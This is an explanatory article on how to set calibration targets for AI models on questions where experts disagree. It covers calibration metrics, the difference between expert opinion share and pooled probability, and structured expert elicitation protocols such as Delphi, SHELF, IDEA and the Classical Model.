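# Setting calibration targets for AI on questions where experts disagree

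## What calibration means when experts disagree

Calibration is how closely the probabilities that a person or a model states match how often the claims turn out to be true. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Researchers test AI systems in the same way, by asking a model many questions with known answers, recording the probability it gives for each answer, and comparing those probabilities with the share of answers that were right.

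People also ask language models questions that have no known answer, such as whether drought brought down the Bronze Age kingdoms of the eastern Mediterranean or whether seed oils cause inflammation. These are contested empirical questions, meaning questions of fact on which informed experts give materially different answers and which nobody can yet settle by observation. A model can state a probability for an answer to such a question, and users may act on that probability, but evaluators have no known answer to check it against. They need another calibration target, meaning a probability or distribution that they can compare with the model's stated uncertainty or train the model to match. One option is a reference distribution, which is a probability distribution built from the probabilities that experts give under a documented procedure.

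Without a target of this kind, evaluators use rules of thumb. In one audit in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026), an automated auditor asks a model about contested topics, such as seed oils and the Bronze Age collapse, and counts the answers that contain no hedging words. It then tests whether the unhedged share exceeds 33%, assuming that a well-calibrated model hedges on at least 67% of contested topics. That figure is a guess about contested topics in general and is not specific to any claim, so a model could pass while hedging in the same words on a claim to which most experts assign a probability of 0.95 and on one to which they assign 0.5.

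### Scoring probabilities against known answers

The probability that a person or model assigns to a claim is a credence. Exact credences rarely repeat often enough to count, so evaluators sort them into bins, for instance all those between 0.7 and 0.8, and compare the average credence in each bin with the fraction of its claims that are true. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the size of the bins:

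ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |fₘ − pₘ|

Here N is the number of claims, nₘ the number in bin m, fₘ the fraction of those claims that are true, and pₘ their average stated probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 to five claims, of which four are true, and 0.6 to five others, of which one is true. The gap between pₘ and fₘ is zero in the 0.8 bin and 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 in the 0.6 bin. Each bin holds half the claims, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

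The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each stated probability p and the outcome o, where o is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Lower Brier scores are better, and the same model scores 0.24. A second model that assigns 0.5 to every claim has an ECE of exactly zero, because five of the ten claims are true. Its Brier score is 0.25, slightly worse than the first model's, because it never separates likely claims from unlikely ones. A model can therefore have a low ECE even if its probabilities contain no information beyond the base rate.

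The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true credence. A forecaster with credence q who states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p = q. Some natural-looking scores lack this property. For example, under a penalty of |p − o|, where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, a forecaster whose credence is 0.6 does best by stating 1.

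### What happens when there is no answer

Both formulas contain the answers, as o in the Brier score and as f in the ECE. Propriety also depends on them, because the proof takes an expectation over the possible answers and a forecast receives a score only once the answer is known.

A single answer would not be enough to judge calibration either. Suppose a decisive trial showed that seed oils cause inflammation. A model that had given the claim a probability of 0.7 would get a Brier penalty of 0.09, and one that had given it 0.9 would get 0.01. We could not tell from these scores which model is calibrated, since a calibrated model gives 0.7 to many claims that turn out true and to many that turn out false. Evidence of calibration builds up slowly even over many questions. If a calibrated model gives 0.7 to each of 100 unrelated claims, the number that turn out true will vary by chance between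 about 61 and 79 in most such batches. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* that good calibration across a dataset might not carry over to any one future prediction.

People who work with expert judgement faced this problem long before language models existed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the usual definition of statistical accuracy, under which an expert's 90% intervals should contain 90% of the true values. But the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) acknowledges that nobody can demonstrate this analytically while the truth is unknown, and it relies on the quality of the procedure instead. This gives weaker assurance, since a careful procedure may make accuracy more likely but doesn't measure it. Cooke and Goossens take a stricter view in *TU Delft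 Expert Judgment Data Base*, where they hold that a problem suits expert judgement only if relevant theories and measurements exist but the quantity itself can't practically be measured. The speed of light doesn't qualify because physicists have measured it, and the proclivities of a god don't because there are no experts on them in the relevant sense. The toxicity of a substance for humans does qualify, because ethics forbids the experiment but there are data from other species. Where such related measurements exist, an analyst can ask the experts about them and score the answers. The scores give indirect evidence about the experts but none about the contested claim itself.

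### Three things a target could stand for

Suppose an evaluator asks ten experts for their credence in a claim. Seven say 0.6 and three say 0.2. The evaluator could turn those replies into a target in at least three ways.

Suppose seven experts have a credence of 0.6 in a claim and three have a credence of 0.2. The opinion share is the fraction of experts who accept the claim, which is 70% if accepting means having a credence above 0.5. The pooled probability combines the individual credences into one number. There are several pooling rules, and the simplest, the arithmetic mean, gives (7 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.48. The evaluator can also use the spread of the credences without pooling them. Here they form two clusters 0.4 apart, with no expert near the mean.

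| Target | Value in the example | What it describes | Use it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion share | 70% | How many experts accept the claim | Reporting the state of a field |
| Pooled probability | 0.48 | How likely the claim is on the experts' combined judgement | Advising a decision |
| Spread of credences | Seven at 0.6, three at 0.2 | How far apart the experts are | Showing the range of views |

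The opinion share and the pooled probability are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. In this example, a solid majority of the experts accepts the claim, but the pooled probability is slightly below one half. The share also puts only loose limits on the pooled probability. With seven experts above 0.5 and three below, the mean credence could be anywhere between 0.35 and 0.85. If all ten experts said 0.6, the opinion share would be 100%, but each would still see a 40% chance that the claim is false.

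Mistaking the share of experts who accept a claim for the probability that it is true can lead to bad decisions. A precaution that costs $60,000 and averts a $100,000 loss if the claim is true pays for itself on average only when the claim's probability exceeds 0.6. A user who takes a 70% opinion share for a probability will buy the precaution, whereas a user given the pooled probability of 0.48 will not. So a model that advises on a decision should aim at the pooled probability. If the user wants to know where the field stands, the model should give the opinion share and say that it is a share of experts.

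Neither figure shows how the experts differ. A pooled 0.48 could also come from ten experts who all say 0.48, unlike those in the example. An entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats any difference in confidence as a disagreement, even between people who both accept a claim, and only the spread of the experts' estimates captures disagreement in that sense. The spread is the target to use when a reader needs to see the range of views, or when someone has to decide whether more research is worth the money. Some bodies give a rough version in words, as the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, does with confidence labels that partly reflect agreement.

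In work on expert judgement, Cooke and Goossens similarly distinguish panels by their purpose. A census surveys the views across an expert community, while in a political consensus the organisers give stakeholder groups equal numbers and equal weight. They prefer a "rational consensus", in which the parties commit to a method for producing one distribution before they know the result, and nobody has to adopt that distribution as a personal belief. The choice of goal changes the pooled probability. Cooke and Goossens quote earlier nuclear guidance on earthquake hazard, according to which an outlier on a panel of five might properly get a weight of 1/100 to represent the wider community. Suppose the outlier gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and the other four give it 0.1. The pooled probability is 0.26 with equal weights and about 0.11 with the census weight.

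The NRC wants the community's distribution and holds that decisions should also be based on it, because decision-makers need to know what the technical community as a whole thinks. This conflates describing expert opinion with advising on what is likely to be true. How common a view is among specialists is some evidence for it, but it can also reflect who trained whom, or which method is cheap to run. An AI developer who uses a census of experts as the target for advice should at least know that its weights assume a view is more likely to be right when more experts hold it.

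None of the three targets restores calibration in the strict sense. A model can match the experts' pooled probability on every contested question and still be miscalibrated, because the experts may all be wrong in the same direction.

### Calibrating to a majority vote

A common way to handle disagreement is to take a vote and treat the winning answer as correct. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version of this. Experts label AI responses on matters such as neutrality and the quality of cited sources. When two labels conflict, a senior expert settles the item. When reasonable experts disagree deeply, a larger group decides, by majority vote if it cannot agree. The team then tunes an automated judge until it reproduces the labels. They call this calibrating the judge, which is a different sense of the word from the one used here.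 The procedure produces consistent labels, but a six-to-five split can result in the same label as a unanimous verdict.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows that expected calibration error (ECE) can penalize a classifier for matching human judgments exactly. Suppose a classifier outputs, for every item, the proportions in which people label it. If 70% of people choose A and 30% choose B, it gives A 0.7 and B 0.3. Its top answer always matches the majority vote, so it is scored as right every time, but its confidence averages well below 1. ECE counts this gap as miscalibration. To reduce the error to zero, the classifier would have to be certain even about items on which people disagree.

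They tested the argument on ChaosNLI, a dataset for natural language inference, where a person decides whether one sentence makes a second definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. ChaosNLI has 4,645 sentence pairs, chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, with 100 new labels for each. In one pair, the first sentence describes an elderly woman crafting a design on a loom, and the second is "The woman is sewing". Of the 100 annotators, 35 called the second sentence correct, 34 incorrect and 31 neither. On the part of the dataset they used for their main test, the ideal classifier had an accuracy of 1.00 and an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained for the task, got only 74% of the majority labels right but had a better ECE, 0.14.

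The ideal classifier's accuracy is 1 in every bin, so its ECE is 1 minus the average size of the majority. Since its ECE is 0.25, the majority must have averaged 75%. A newer language model would not change this ECE, which depends only on the size of the majorities.

As a replacement, Baan and colleagues propose to compare the model with the human distribution one item at a time. They offer three measures:

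- The human distribution calibration error (DistCE) is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the human proportions.
- The human entropy calibration error (EntCE) is the entropy of the model's distribution minus that of the human one, where entropy is a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads over the options. A negative value means that the model is more decided than the people.
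- The human ranking calibration score (RankCS) is the share of items on which the model puts all the classes in the same order as the people do.

If people split 0.7, 0.3 and 0 over the three classes on an item, and a model gives 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the DistCE is 0.2 and the EntCE is about −0.29. The model ranks the classes in the same order as people do. Scoring against the majority vote would simply count the model's answer as correct.

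Temperature scaling, a popular way to repair calibration, helped much less on the new measures than on ECE. The method divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities, and a constant above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. It cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, which looks like near-perfect calibration, but lowered the average DistCE only from 0.26 to 0.22. After scaling, the team found fewer items with gross errors but also fewer on which the model matched the annotators almost exactly. These results were the method's best case, because the team had chosen the constant using the test data itself. For comparison, they built two artificial classifiers from random samples of 20 of the 100 votes. On a standard measure of divergence, the error distributions of the two artificial classifiers differed by 0.004, while RoBERTa's differed from that of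 one of them by 0.688 before scaling and 0.611 after.

They describe DistCE as a proper scoring rule, and it is minimized at the human distribution when that distribution is the reference. Against single labels, however, it reduces to the absolute penalty described earlier, and a model would do best by putting all its probability on the most likely class. The measure therefore depends on having many labels per item, which most datasets lack. They also note that annotators may form subgroups, in which case the overall proportions describe none of the subgroups well.

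Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026) extended this finding in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*. They built an artificial dataset with one ambiguous cluster, where the labels split 70 to 30, and corrected a classifier's confidence using majority labels. Its ECE against the majority fell from 3.25% to 1.11%, but its ECE against labels drawn from the true proportions rose from 6.26% to 9.64%. The correction made a reasonable classifier overconfident where the labels were split. They also proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the damage does not shrink, and generally grows, as annotators become more divided.

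The same pattern appears in models that state their confidence in words. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested three small models on scoring educational assessments, and separated the 1,887 decisions on which the human annotators were unanimous from the 213 on which they split two to one. Claude Haiku's ECE was 0.051 on the unanimous decisions and 0.209 on the split ones, and Gemini Lite's rose from 0.066 to 0.374. Some of that rise may come from reasonable doubt, which counts as error when answers are scored against the majority label. Some is surely real failure, because on the split decisions Gemini Lite's confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. ECE measured against majority labels can't show how much of the rise comes from each.

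### Disagreement about labels and disagreement about facts

It is a mistake to apply this solution directly to contested science by replacing the majority opinion of experts with the distribution of their opinions. The reason lies in what annotators disagree about.

*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) uses the word "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the views involved cannot all hold. Whether a comment is toxic, or whether a woman at a loom is sewing, depends partly on how a person draws the boundary of a word, and two careful people can draw it differently without either being wrong. In such cases, the distribution of labels is what we want to know. If 35% of people read a sentence one way, then 0.35 is the correct probability that the next person will read it that way, and collecting more labels will confirm it. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and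 colleagues, 2024) proposes using annotators' disagreement to help decide when a model should abstain on such subjective tasks.

Scientific disagreement has the feature that Plank wanted to set aside, a single correct answer. Either drought was the main cause of the Bronze Age collapse or it was not, so at most one camp is right. Picking a different archaeologist may change the opinion we get, but not what caused the collapse. Suppose we use a proper scoring rule to score a model against the yes-or-no verdict of one of the ten experts, picked at random. The best number for the model to state is 0.7, the opinion share. If we score it against the truth instead, the best number is the credence that the evidence supports, which we cannot work out from the verdicts alone. Developers who train models on soft labels, which are labels expressed as probabilities, face the same choice between expert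 opinion and the truth as the target.

Some questions that seem irreducibly ambiguous have a definite answer. Tao and colleagues list a skin lesion that dermatologists classify differently as an example of irreducible ambiguity, but the lesion is either malignant or not, and a biopsy can often determine which. A patient needs to know the chance that the lesion is malignant, which can differ from the share of dermatologists who call it malignant. If 70% of them call it malignant from a photograph, the chance that it is might be 30% or 95%, depending on how those doctors tend to err.

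So half of Baan and colleagues' argument applies to contested facts. The majority view is a bad target there too, and arguably a worse one, because in the ten-expert example it would push a model toward certainty in a claim to which no expert gives a probability above 0.6. Their remedy applies only if the evaluator wants to report the state of a field. In their 2024 paper, Baan and colleagues warn that researchers sometimes read a model's output as confidence in an answer and sometimes read the same output as a forecast of how people will label, and they recommend representing the two separately. A model's "70%" on a contested fact can be read in the same two ways.

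### Why experts disagree

Whether a probability can represent a disagreement depends on why the experts disagree. A presentation posted by the FDA, the US food and drug regulator, contrasts two general views. The traditional view is that experts who disagree are either incompetent or biased by ideology, worldview or private interest. The alternative is that even the most competent and unbiased experts will differ, because real problems are complex and badly structured and people think about them in different ways. If the traditional view were right, an evaluator would only have to find the good expert and copy that person's credence. The alternative view gives evaluators a reason to include several experts and ask why they differ.

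Experts may disagree because they have seen different evidence. One may have read an unpublished trial, while another has spent years working with the animal data. A probability represents this easily, since a credence always reflects what the expert knows. Differences in evidence are also the easiest cause of disagreement to reduce, and the NRC lists sharing common data among the essential attributes of an elicitation.

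Experts may also disagree because they interpret the same evidence through different models of the world. In the ten-expert example, the seven might believe in a mechanism that makes the claim 60% likely and the three in one that makes it 20% likely. A probability can represent this too, as a weighted average over the mechanisms. The mean of 0.48 in effect gives the first mechanism a 70% chance of being right, because seven of the ten experts rely on it. But the average hides the split between the two groups, and a smooth curve can hide it too. In one of its own projects, the NRC had analysts fit standard bell-like or skewed curves to the experts' judgements. It later acknowledged that in a few cases these curves may have masked distributions with several peaks, each standing for a competing "model of the world". When disagreement has this cause, the spread of the experts' judgements is a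 more informative target than their average.

Experts can also give different answers because they read the question differently. The NRC warns of unintentional disagreements that come from semantics or confusion. "Do seed oils cause inflammation?" doesn't specify which oils, at what dose, compared with which other fat, or by which blood marker. An expert who says 0.8 about replacing fish oil and one who says 0.1 about replacing butter may agree on every fact. Averaging their answers gives 0.45 for a claim that neither has considered. The question should be rewritten or split in two, because no probability can resolve the ambiguity.

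Values are the hardest to keep out. Simola, Mengolini and Bolado-Lavin (2005), in *Formal Expert Judgement*, separate factual judgements, which can be right or wrong, from value judgements, which express preferences among alternatives. A probability for "the pesticide is safe" mixes a factual judgement about whether the pesticide raises cancer risk with a value judgement about whether the increase is acceptable. Fileva, in *What Do Experts Know?*, argues that expert opinion often contains such elements from outside the expert's domain. The opinion share is especially vulnerable to them, because accepting a claim means deciding that the evidence is good enough. A toxicologist who worries most about missing a hazard may accept that a pesticide is harmful at a lower credence than a colleague who worries most about false alarms. Asking both for a probability instead of a verdict removes some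 of that difference, though their values can still affect the number.

### Structured expert elicitation

An evaluator needs the experts' credences to compute a pooled probability or a spread, but published papers and opinion surveys seldom contain them. Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probabilities, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discusses its use for estimating the risks of AI. Formal work with expert opinion goes back to the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, as Simola and colleagues recount, but the probabilistic form developed in nuclear safety, where the accidents that mattered most were too rare for their probability to be estimated from past cases. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) traces one beginning to March 1972, when an adviser to the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen,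 an MIT engineer whom the commission had recruited to estimate the probability and consequences of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen's study, published in 1975, relied heavily on expert judgement where data were missing. The next large American study of reactor risk, known as NUREG-1150, turned this practice into a method. *Expert Opinion in Risk Analysis* (Hora and Iman, 1989) lists the principles its organisers adopted after criticism of earlier work, including a diverse choice of experts, training against bias and full documentation. *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* (Keeney and von Winterfeldt, 1991) describes how much the procedure mattered in one large nuclear study. Peer reviewers strongly criticised the first round, which was staffed mostly with in-house experts and members of the project team. For the second round, the organisers trained the experts,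 helped them break their judgements into parts, and questioned each of them separately. This round produced about 1,000 probability distributions from some 40 specialists at universities, consulting firms and national laboratories, and reviewers received it much better.

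## Framing the questions, choosing the experts and running the panel

Before any expert gives a probability, the organisers have to turn the dispute into a question with only one meaning, unlike the ambiguous seed-oil question. For example, experts might disagree about whether carboxymethylcellulose, a thickener used in ice cream, sauces and bread, is bad for the gut.

### Wording the question

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) turns to expert panels when the data for a risk assessment run out. EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) recommends asking about a quantity that someone could observe at least in principle, in units the experts normally use, with the place and time fixed. For the additive, it takes several attempts to get there:

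1. "Is carboxymethylcellulose bad for the gut?" Experts could disagree about what counts as bad.
2. "Does carboxymethylcellulose cause gut inflammation?" This names an effect but no dose, and the effect could be in a few people or in most.
3. "Does eating 5 grams of it a day for a year cause gut inflammation in healthy adults?" The dose is now fixed, but not how to measure inflammation or how large an increase counts.
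4. "Suppose that researchers randomly assigned 20,000 adults in the EU, aged 18 to 60 and without bowel disease, to two diets for twelve months. The diets were identical except that one contained 5 grams of carboxymethylcellulose a day and the other none, and everyone kept to them. At the end, how many more people per 1,000 would have a faecal calprotectin level above 250 micrograms per gram on the diet with the additive than on the other?"

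Faecal calprotectin is a protein in stool that rises when the gut is inflamed. Probably nobody will run this trial, but it would have a definite result, so each expert can give a probability distribution for it. If the organisers want a single credence instead, they can ask for the probability that the difference exceeds, say, 5 people per 1,000. That threshold reflects a value judgement about how much harm matters, which the organisers should make openly rather than leave to each expert. Anyone who later compares an AI model with the panel has to give the model the fourth wording too, because the experts' answers don't apply to the first.

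Several precise wordings can serve the same purpose, and some are easier to answer. EFSA gives an invented example in which a risk model needs the factor by which bacteria in a food multiply or die between the border and the consumer. People who handle the food think in contamination levels rather than growth factors, so the organisers ask them to assume that a consignment crosses the border with 100 colony-forming units per gram (a count of live bacteria) and to estimate the level when it reaches the consumer. Dividing that estimate by 100 gives the factor. The organisers reject a question about the level that only 5% of consignments would exceed, because it is harder to think about, even though it would separate variation between consignments from scientific uncertainty. They also consider asking how many hours the food would be warmer than 28 °C, which requires knowledge of transport but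 very little knowledge of bacteria.

Some question formats force experts to give answers they don't believe. In *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, Hanea and Nane (2021) imagine asking experts how many of ten healthy coral reefs will become diseased. An expert whose median is one can go no lower than zero for the 5th percentile. If that zero is treated as a point on a continuous scale, it implies a 5% chance that a negative number of reefs will become diseased.

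The units in a question can also affect experts' answers. In *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) asked three specialists in motor neurone disease ten questions with known answers. One specialist's answers were far from the others' only on the four questions that asked for a number per 100,000 people instead of a percentage, and those answers moved closer after the three had talked. The Classical Model, which weights experts by their performance on questions with known answers, gave this specialist a weight of zero. Without those four questions, the weight would have been 0.45, the highest of the three. The organisers could have caught a problem like this by testing the questions on someone outside the panel.

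### Conditions and parts

The fourth wording is conditional, so experts estimate what would happen at 5 grams a day without having to guess how much of the additive people actually eat. Conditions can also be counterfactual. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study in which nine experts estimated quantities such as fish catches and days spent sportfishing in the North American Great Lakes. They estimated each quantity for the lakes as they are and as they would be if ships had never introduced invasive species, all else being equal. The difference gives the estimated damage, though nobody can observe the second state. The phrase "all else being equal" needs care, because experts may differ on whether to assume that anglers would have behaved differently in cleaner lakes.

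Splitting a question into parts can show where a disagreement lies. Suppose the additive could cause inflammation by thinning the mucus that protects the gut wall. Write H for the claim that the trial would find more than 5 extra cases per 1,000, and M for the claim that 5 grams a day thins the mucus by at least a fifth. Then

P(H) = P(H | M) × P(M) + P(H | not M) × P(not M)

Two experts both put the chance of H at 0.4 if the mucus thins (M) and at 0.05 if it doesn't. The first gives M a probability of 0.9, so P(H) is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.365. The second gives M a probability of only 0.2 and gets 0.12. If the organisers had asked only about H, they would have seen that the experts' answers differed but not why. Asking about M and the conditional probabilities as well shows that the experts disagree only about whether the mucus thins, which a much smaller study could measure.

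Splitting a question adds work, because each part needs its own careful wording. To decide which parts need a panel, EFSA suggests changing one part at a time from a low to a high plausible value and seeing how far the result moves. Here, moving P(M) from 0.2 to 0.9 shifts P(H) by 0.245. With P(M) at 0.5, moving P(H | not M) from 0.02 to 0.08 shifts P(H) by only 0.03, so a rough estimate is enough for that part.

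Answers to the parts may also depend on each other. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) advise asking clinicians separately about outcomes for patients who get a treatment and for patients who don't, because clinicians know these outcomes better than odds ratios. But an expert tends to anchor one estimate on the other, so the analyst can't treat the two answers as independent.

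### Choosing the experts

EFSA starts with a table whose rows list the kinds of knowledge a question requires and whose columns list the kinds of people who might have it. The organisers choose a panel that covers every essential row. For the additive, the rows might include gut physiology, food chemistry and the conduct of dietary trials. To find candidates, EFSA asks known experts to suggest others. Because people tend to recommend those they agree with, EFSA also proposes asking for "counter-experts", who are known to hold opposing views.

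On a contested question, the pooled answer depends partly on how many experts come from each school. In the ten-expert example, the pooled probability would fall from 0.48 to 0.40 if the panel had five experts from each camp instead of seven from one and three from the other, even with everyone's views unchanged. Drawing names at random from a list of qualified people represents each school roughly in proportion to its size, whereas inviting equal numbers from each gives a small school more weight than its size. Either method is defensible, but the organisers should choose one before they know the experts' credences. Jiang and colleagues also recommend recording why people decline, because those keen to take part may hold stronger views than those who aren't.

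Eminence is a poor guide to how well an expert will answer. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of one another correlated with years of experience and publication record but not with performance on questions with known answers. So among candidates who clearly know the subject, the organisers gain more from choosing someone who reasons from different evidence than from choosing someone more famous.

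Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because the people who know most about a product often make it or have staked a career on it. Two of the three specialists in Williams and colleagues' study had helped write the grant application for the trial they were advising on. Organisers can require everyone to disclose their interests and can exclude people with the most serious conflicts. They can also let someone advise the panel without giving probabilities. In EFSA's invented case, a food importer attends the discussion as an adviser on transport but need not give any probabilities, because importers may never have measured the bacteria. A manufacturer's toxicologist could take part in the additive panel on the same terms.

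Most protocols recommend between 4 and 10 experts, according to a review of clinical-trial elicitations by Morgan, Wason and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters*. They also cite an argument that each expert beyond the twelfth adds less. One reason is that experts who trained together and read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. If n experts' errors are equally large on average and every pair of experts has an error correlation of ρ, their average estimate is only as accurate as that of a smaller number of independent experts:

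effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts (ρ) is 0.2, ten experts count as 3.6 independent experts and twenty count as 4.2. If ρ is 0.67, ten count as 1.4 and twenty as 1.5. Williams and colleagues report that an earlier analysis found correlations of 0.67 or higher between experts in 93% of the elicitation studies tested, though this is not necessarily the average over all pairs. In their own panel, the three pairs had correlations of 0.68, −0.02 and −0.63.

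If the correlation is that high throughout a panel, outsiders are very valuable. The average of ten such experts has 70% of the error variance of one expert. Adding ten more from the same background would reduce this to 69%, while adding one expert whose errors are independent of theirs would reduce it to 59%.

### Four ways to run a panel

Organisers usually begin by sending the experts a summary of the evidence and letting them practise on an unrelated question, such as tomorrow's noon temperature. Protocols differ mainly in whether the experts then talk to each other and in who produces the final distribution.

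Delphi, which developed from RAND's early work on expert opinion, replaces conversation with written rounds. In EFSA's version, each expert fills in a questionnaire with a probability distribution and the reasons for it. The organisers circulate an anonymous summary, the experts revise their answers, and after a fixed number of rounds an analyst averages the distributions with equal weights. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes a small application in which three melanoma specialists estimated how often the cancer spreads in certain patients, first alone and then after seeing the others' numbers and reasons. Older forms of Delphi continue until the experts agree, but agreement has no settled definition, and studies of single values have set the threshold anywhere from 51% to 80% of the panel. Delphi suits experts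 who don't share a language or can't travel, but an expert who misreads a written question may keep misreading it in every round.

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies on discussion. A trained facilitator takes the group through these steps:

1. The experts declare their interests and describe the evidence they are relying on.
2. Each expert privately gives a lowest and highest value, then a median and quartiles. Asking for the extremes first is meant to limit anchoring and overconfidence.
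3. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's values and shows the curves to the group.
4. The experts discuss why they differ and agree on one distribution.
5. The facilitator spells out what that distribution implies, and the experts adjust it if it looks wrong.

We can't expect experts who disagree deeply to adopt a single belief in step 4, so SHELF has them judge what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after hearing the whole discussion. In *Pain score distribution*, a study of two operations for elbow fractures, surgical experts concluded that such an observer would expect median pain scores of 14 out of 50 after one operation and 17 after the other, with standard deviations of 9 and 12. Experts can accept this as a fair summary without believing it themselves, so on a contested question the agreed distribution may not match any panel member's own credence.

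IDEA, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", combines private answers with conversation. Jiang and colleagues first have each expert answer four questions alone: the lowest plausible value, the highest, the best estimate, and how confident the expert is, from 50% to 100%, that the truth lies between the two limits. An analyst plots the answers without names, and the facilitator asks the experts why their answers differ. About 15 minutes is generally enough to discuss two quantities. Everyone then answers again in private, and the analyst combines the second answers, usually by averaging.

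Experts choose their own confidence levels, so the analyst must first convert their ranges to a common level. A simple rule multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by the ratio of the common level to the expert's level. If an expert gives a lowest value of 2, a best estimate of 8 and a highest value of 20, with 60% confidence, the 80% range runs from 8 − 6 × 80/60 = 0 to 8 + 12 × 80/60 = 24.

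In the Classical Model, an analyst traditionally interviews each expert alone and face to face. The analyst can correct a misreading on the spot, but no expert hears another's argument before answering. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity, including those in a set of seed questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. The experts' scores on the seed questions determine their weights in the final average. Hanea and Nane report that some organisers hold workshops instead of individual interviews, so that experts can clear up ambiguities together before answering separately.

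| Protocol | What each expert gives | Do experts talk? | How the result is reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi (EFSA's version) | A distribution and reasons, in every round | No, they see anonymous summaries | Equal-weight average of the last round | No travel, but several rounds of each expert's time |
| SHELF | Limits, median and quartiles | Yes, usually face to face | Agreement on one distribution | A workshop, ideally for 6 to 10 experts, and a skilled facilitator |
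| IDEA | Limits, best estimate and confidence, twice | Yes, between the two estimates | Average of the second estimates | 10 to 20 experts, 2 weeks to 4 months of preparation and 2 to 6 weeks of elicitation |
| Classical Model | Three percentiles, also for seed questions | Not about their answers | Average weighted by seed scores | An interview per expert or a workshop of half a day to three days, and at least ten seed questions per discipline |

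Any of these is expensive for a developer who wants targets for hundreds of contested questions. There are lighter versions, such as the semi-formal method that EFSA's courses cover alongside Delphi, Sheffield and the Classical Model (Sahlin, 2024, *Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation*).

IDEA seems the best default for contested questions. It lets experts correct misunderstandings but keeps a separate distribution for each, from which an evaluator can compute a pooled probability or a spread. SHELF's final step removes the spread. Soares and colleagues warn that consensus methods may make the distribution artificially narrow, and consider them less suitable for deciding whether to pay for more research.

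### What researchers use in practice

Morgan and colleagues searched in October 2024 for studies that elicited experts' beliefs about treatment effects, or about how relevant other data were, for use in clinical trials. They found 41 that met their criteria, excluding papers they could not access for free. By their count, 12 used behavioural aggregation, in which the experts agree on a distribution through discussion, and 17 used mathematical pooling, in which an analyst combines the experts' distributions with a formula. However, they cite 13 studies for the first method and 10 for the second, so it is unclear which is more common. Of the 14 studies of rare diseases, 8 relied on discussion.

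More than half of the 41 used some variant of SHELF. Since at most 13 reached their result by discussion, at least eight must have used parts of SHELF without its group agreement. Only 22 reported training their experts. These figures show what trial statisticians find practical, but they are not evidence about accuracy.

### Does discussion improve judgements?

There is little direct evidence on how well methods for running expert panels perform. In 2014, EFSA knew of no published evidence on the Sheffield method's performance, partly because the method doesn't include questions with known answers. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) complains that expert judgement in natural resource management often comes from informal and largely untested procedures. Delphi's record is longer but mixed. In a favourable case from 1977,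 a Delphi panel's forecast of a new product's first two years of sales was off by 3 to 4%, compared with about 20% for earlier unstructured forecasts. But this was only one product, and the rounds of revision may have contributed little to the panel's success.

Williams and colleagues made what they describe as the first direct comparison of SHELF with the Classical Model. Their three specialists answered the ten questions alone and then as a group under SHELF. The team scored each person's answers, the equal-weight average, the Classical Model's weighted average and the group's agreed distributions. To keep the test of the Classical Model fair, they set its weights for each question using only the other nine.

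The group's distributions did best on a logarithmic score, which rewards putting a high density on the true value. They scored 34.9, where lower is better, against 36.3 for the Classical Model, 37.3 for equal weighting and between 40.2 and 48.5 for the individuals. The group also led on a quadratic score, where higher is better, with 0.64 against about 0.5 for both the Classical Model and equal weighting. But the Classical Model's medians were closer to the truth, with a squared error of 14.7 against 18.8 for the group and 26.6 for equal weighting.

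With three people and ten questions, differences of this size could easily be luck. The design also can't separate the effect of discussion from that of thinking about the questions a second time, which would require a comparison group that answers twice without discussion. Some of the improvement clearly came from understanding the questions better. On two questions that everyone had overestimated, the group got closer after reconsidering the time period in the wording. Clearer wording might have produced the same improvement without a meeting.

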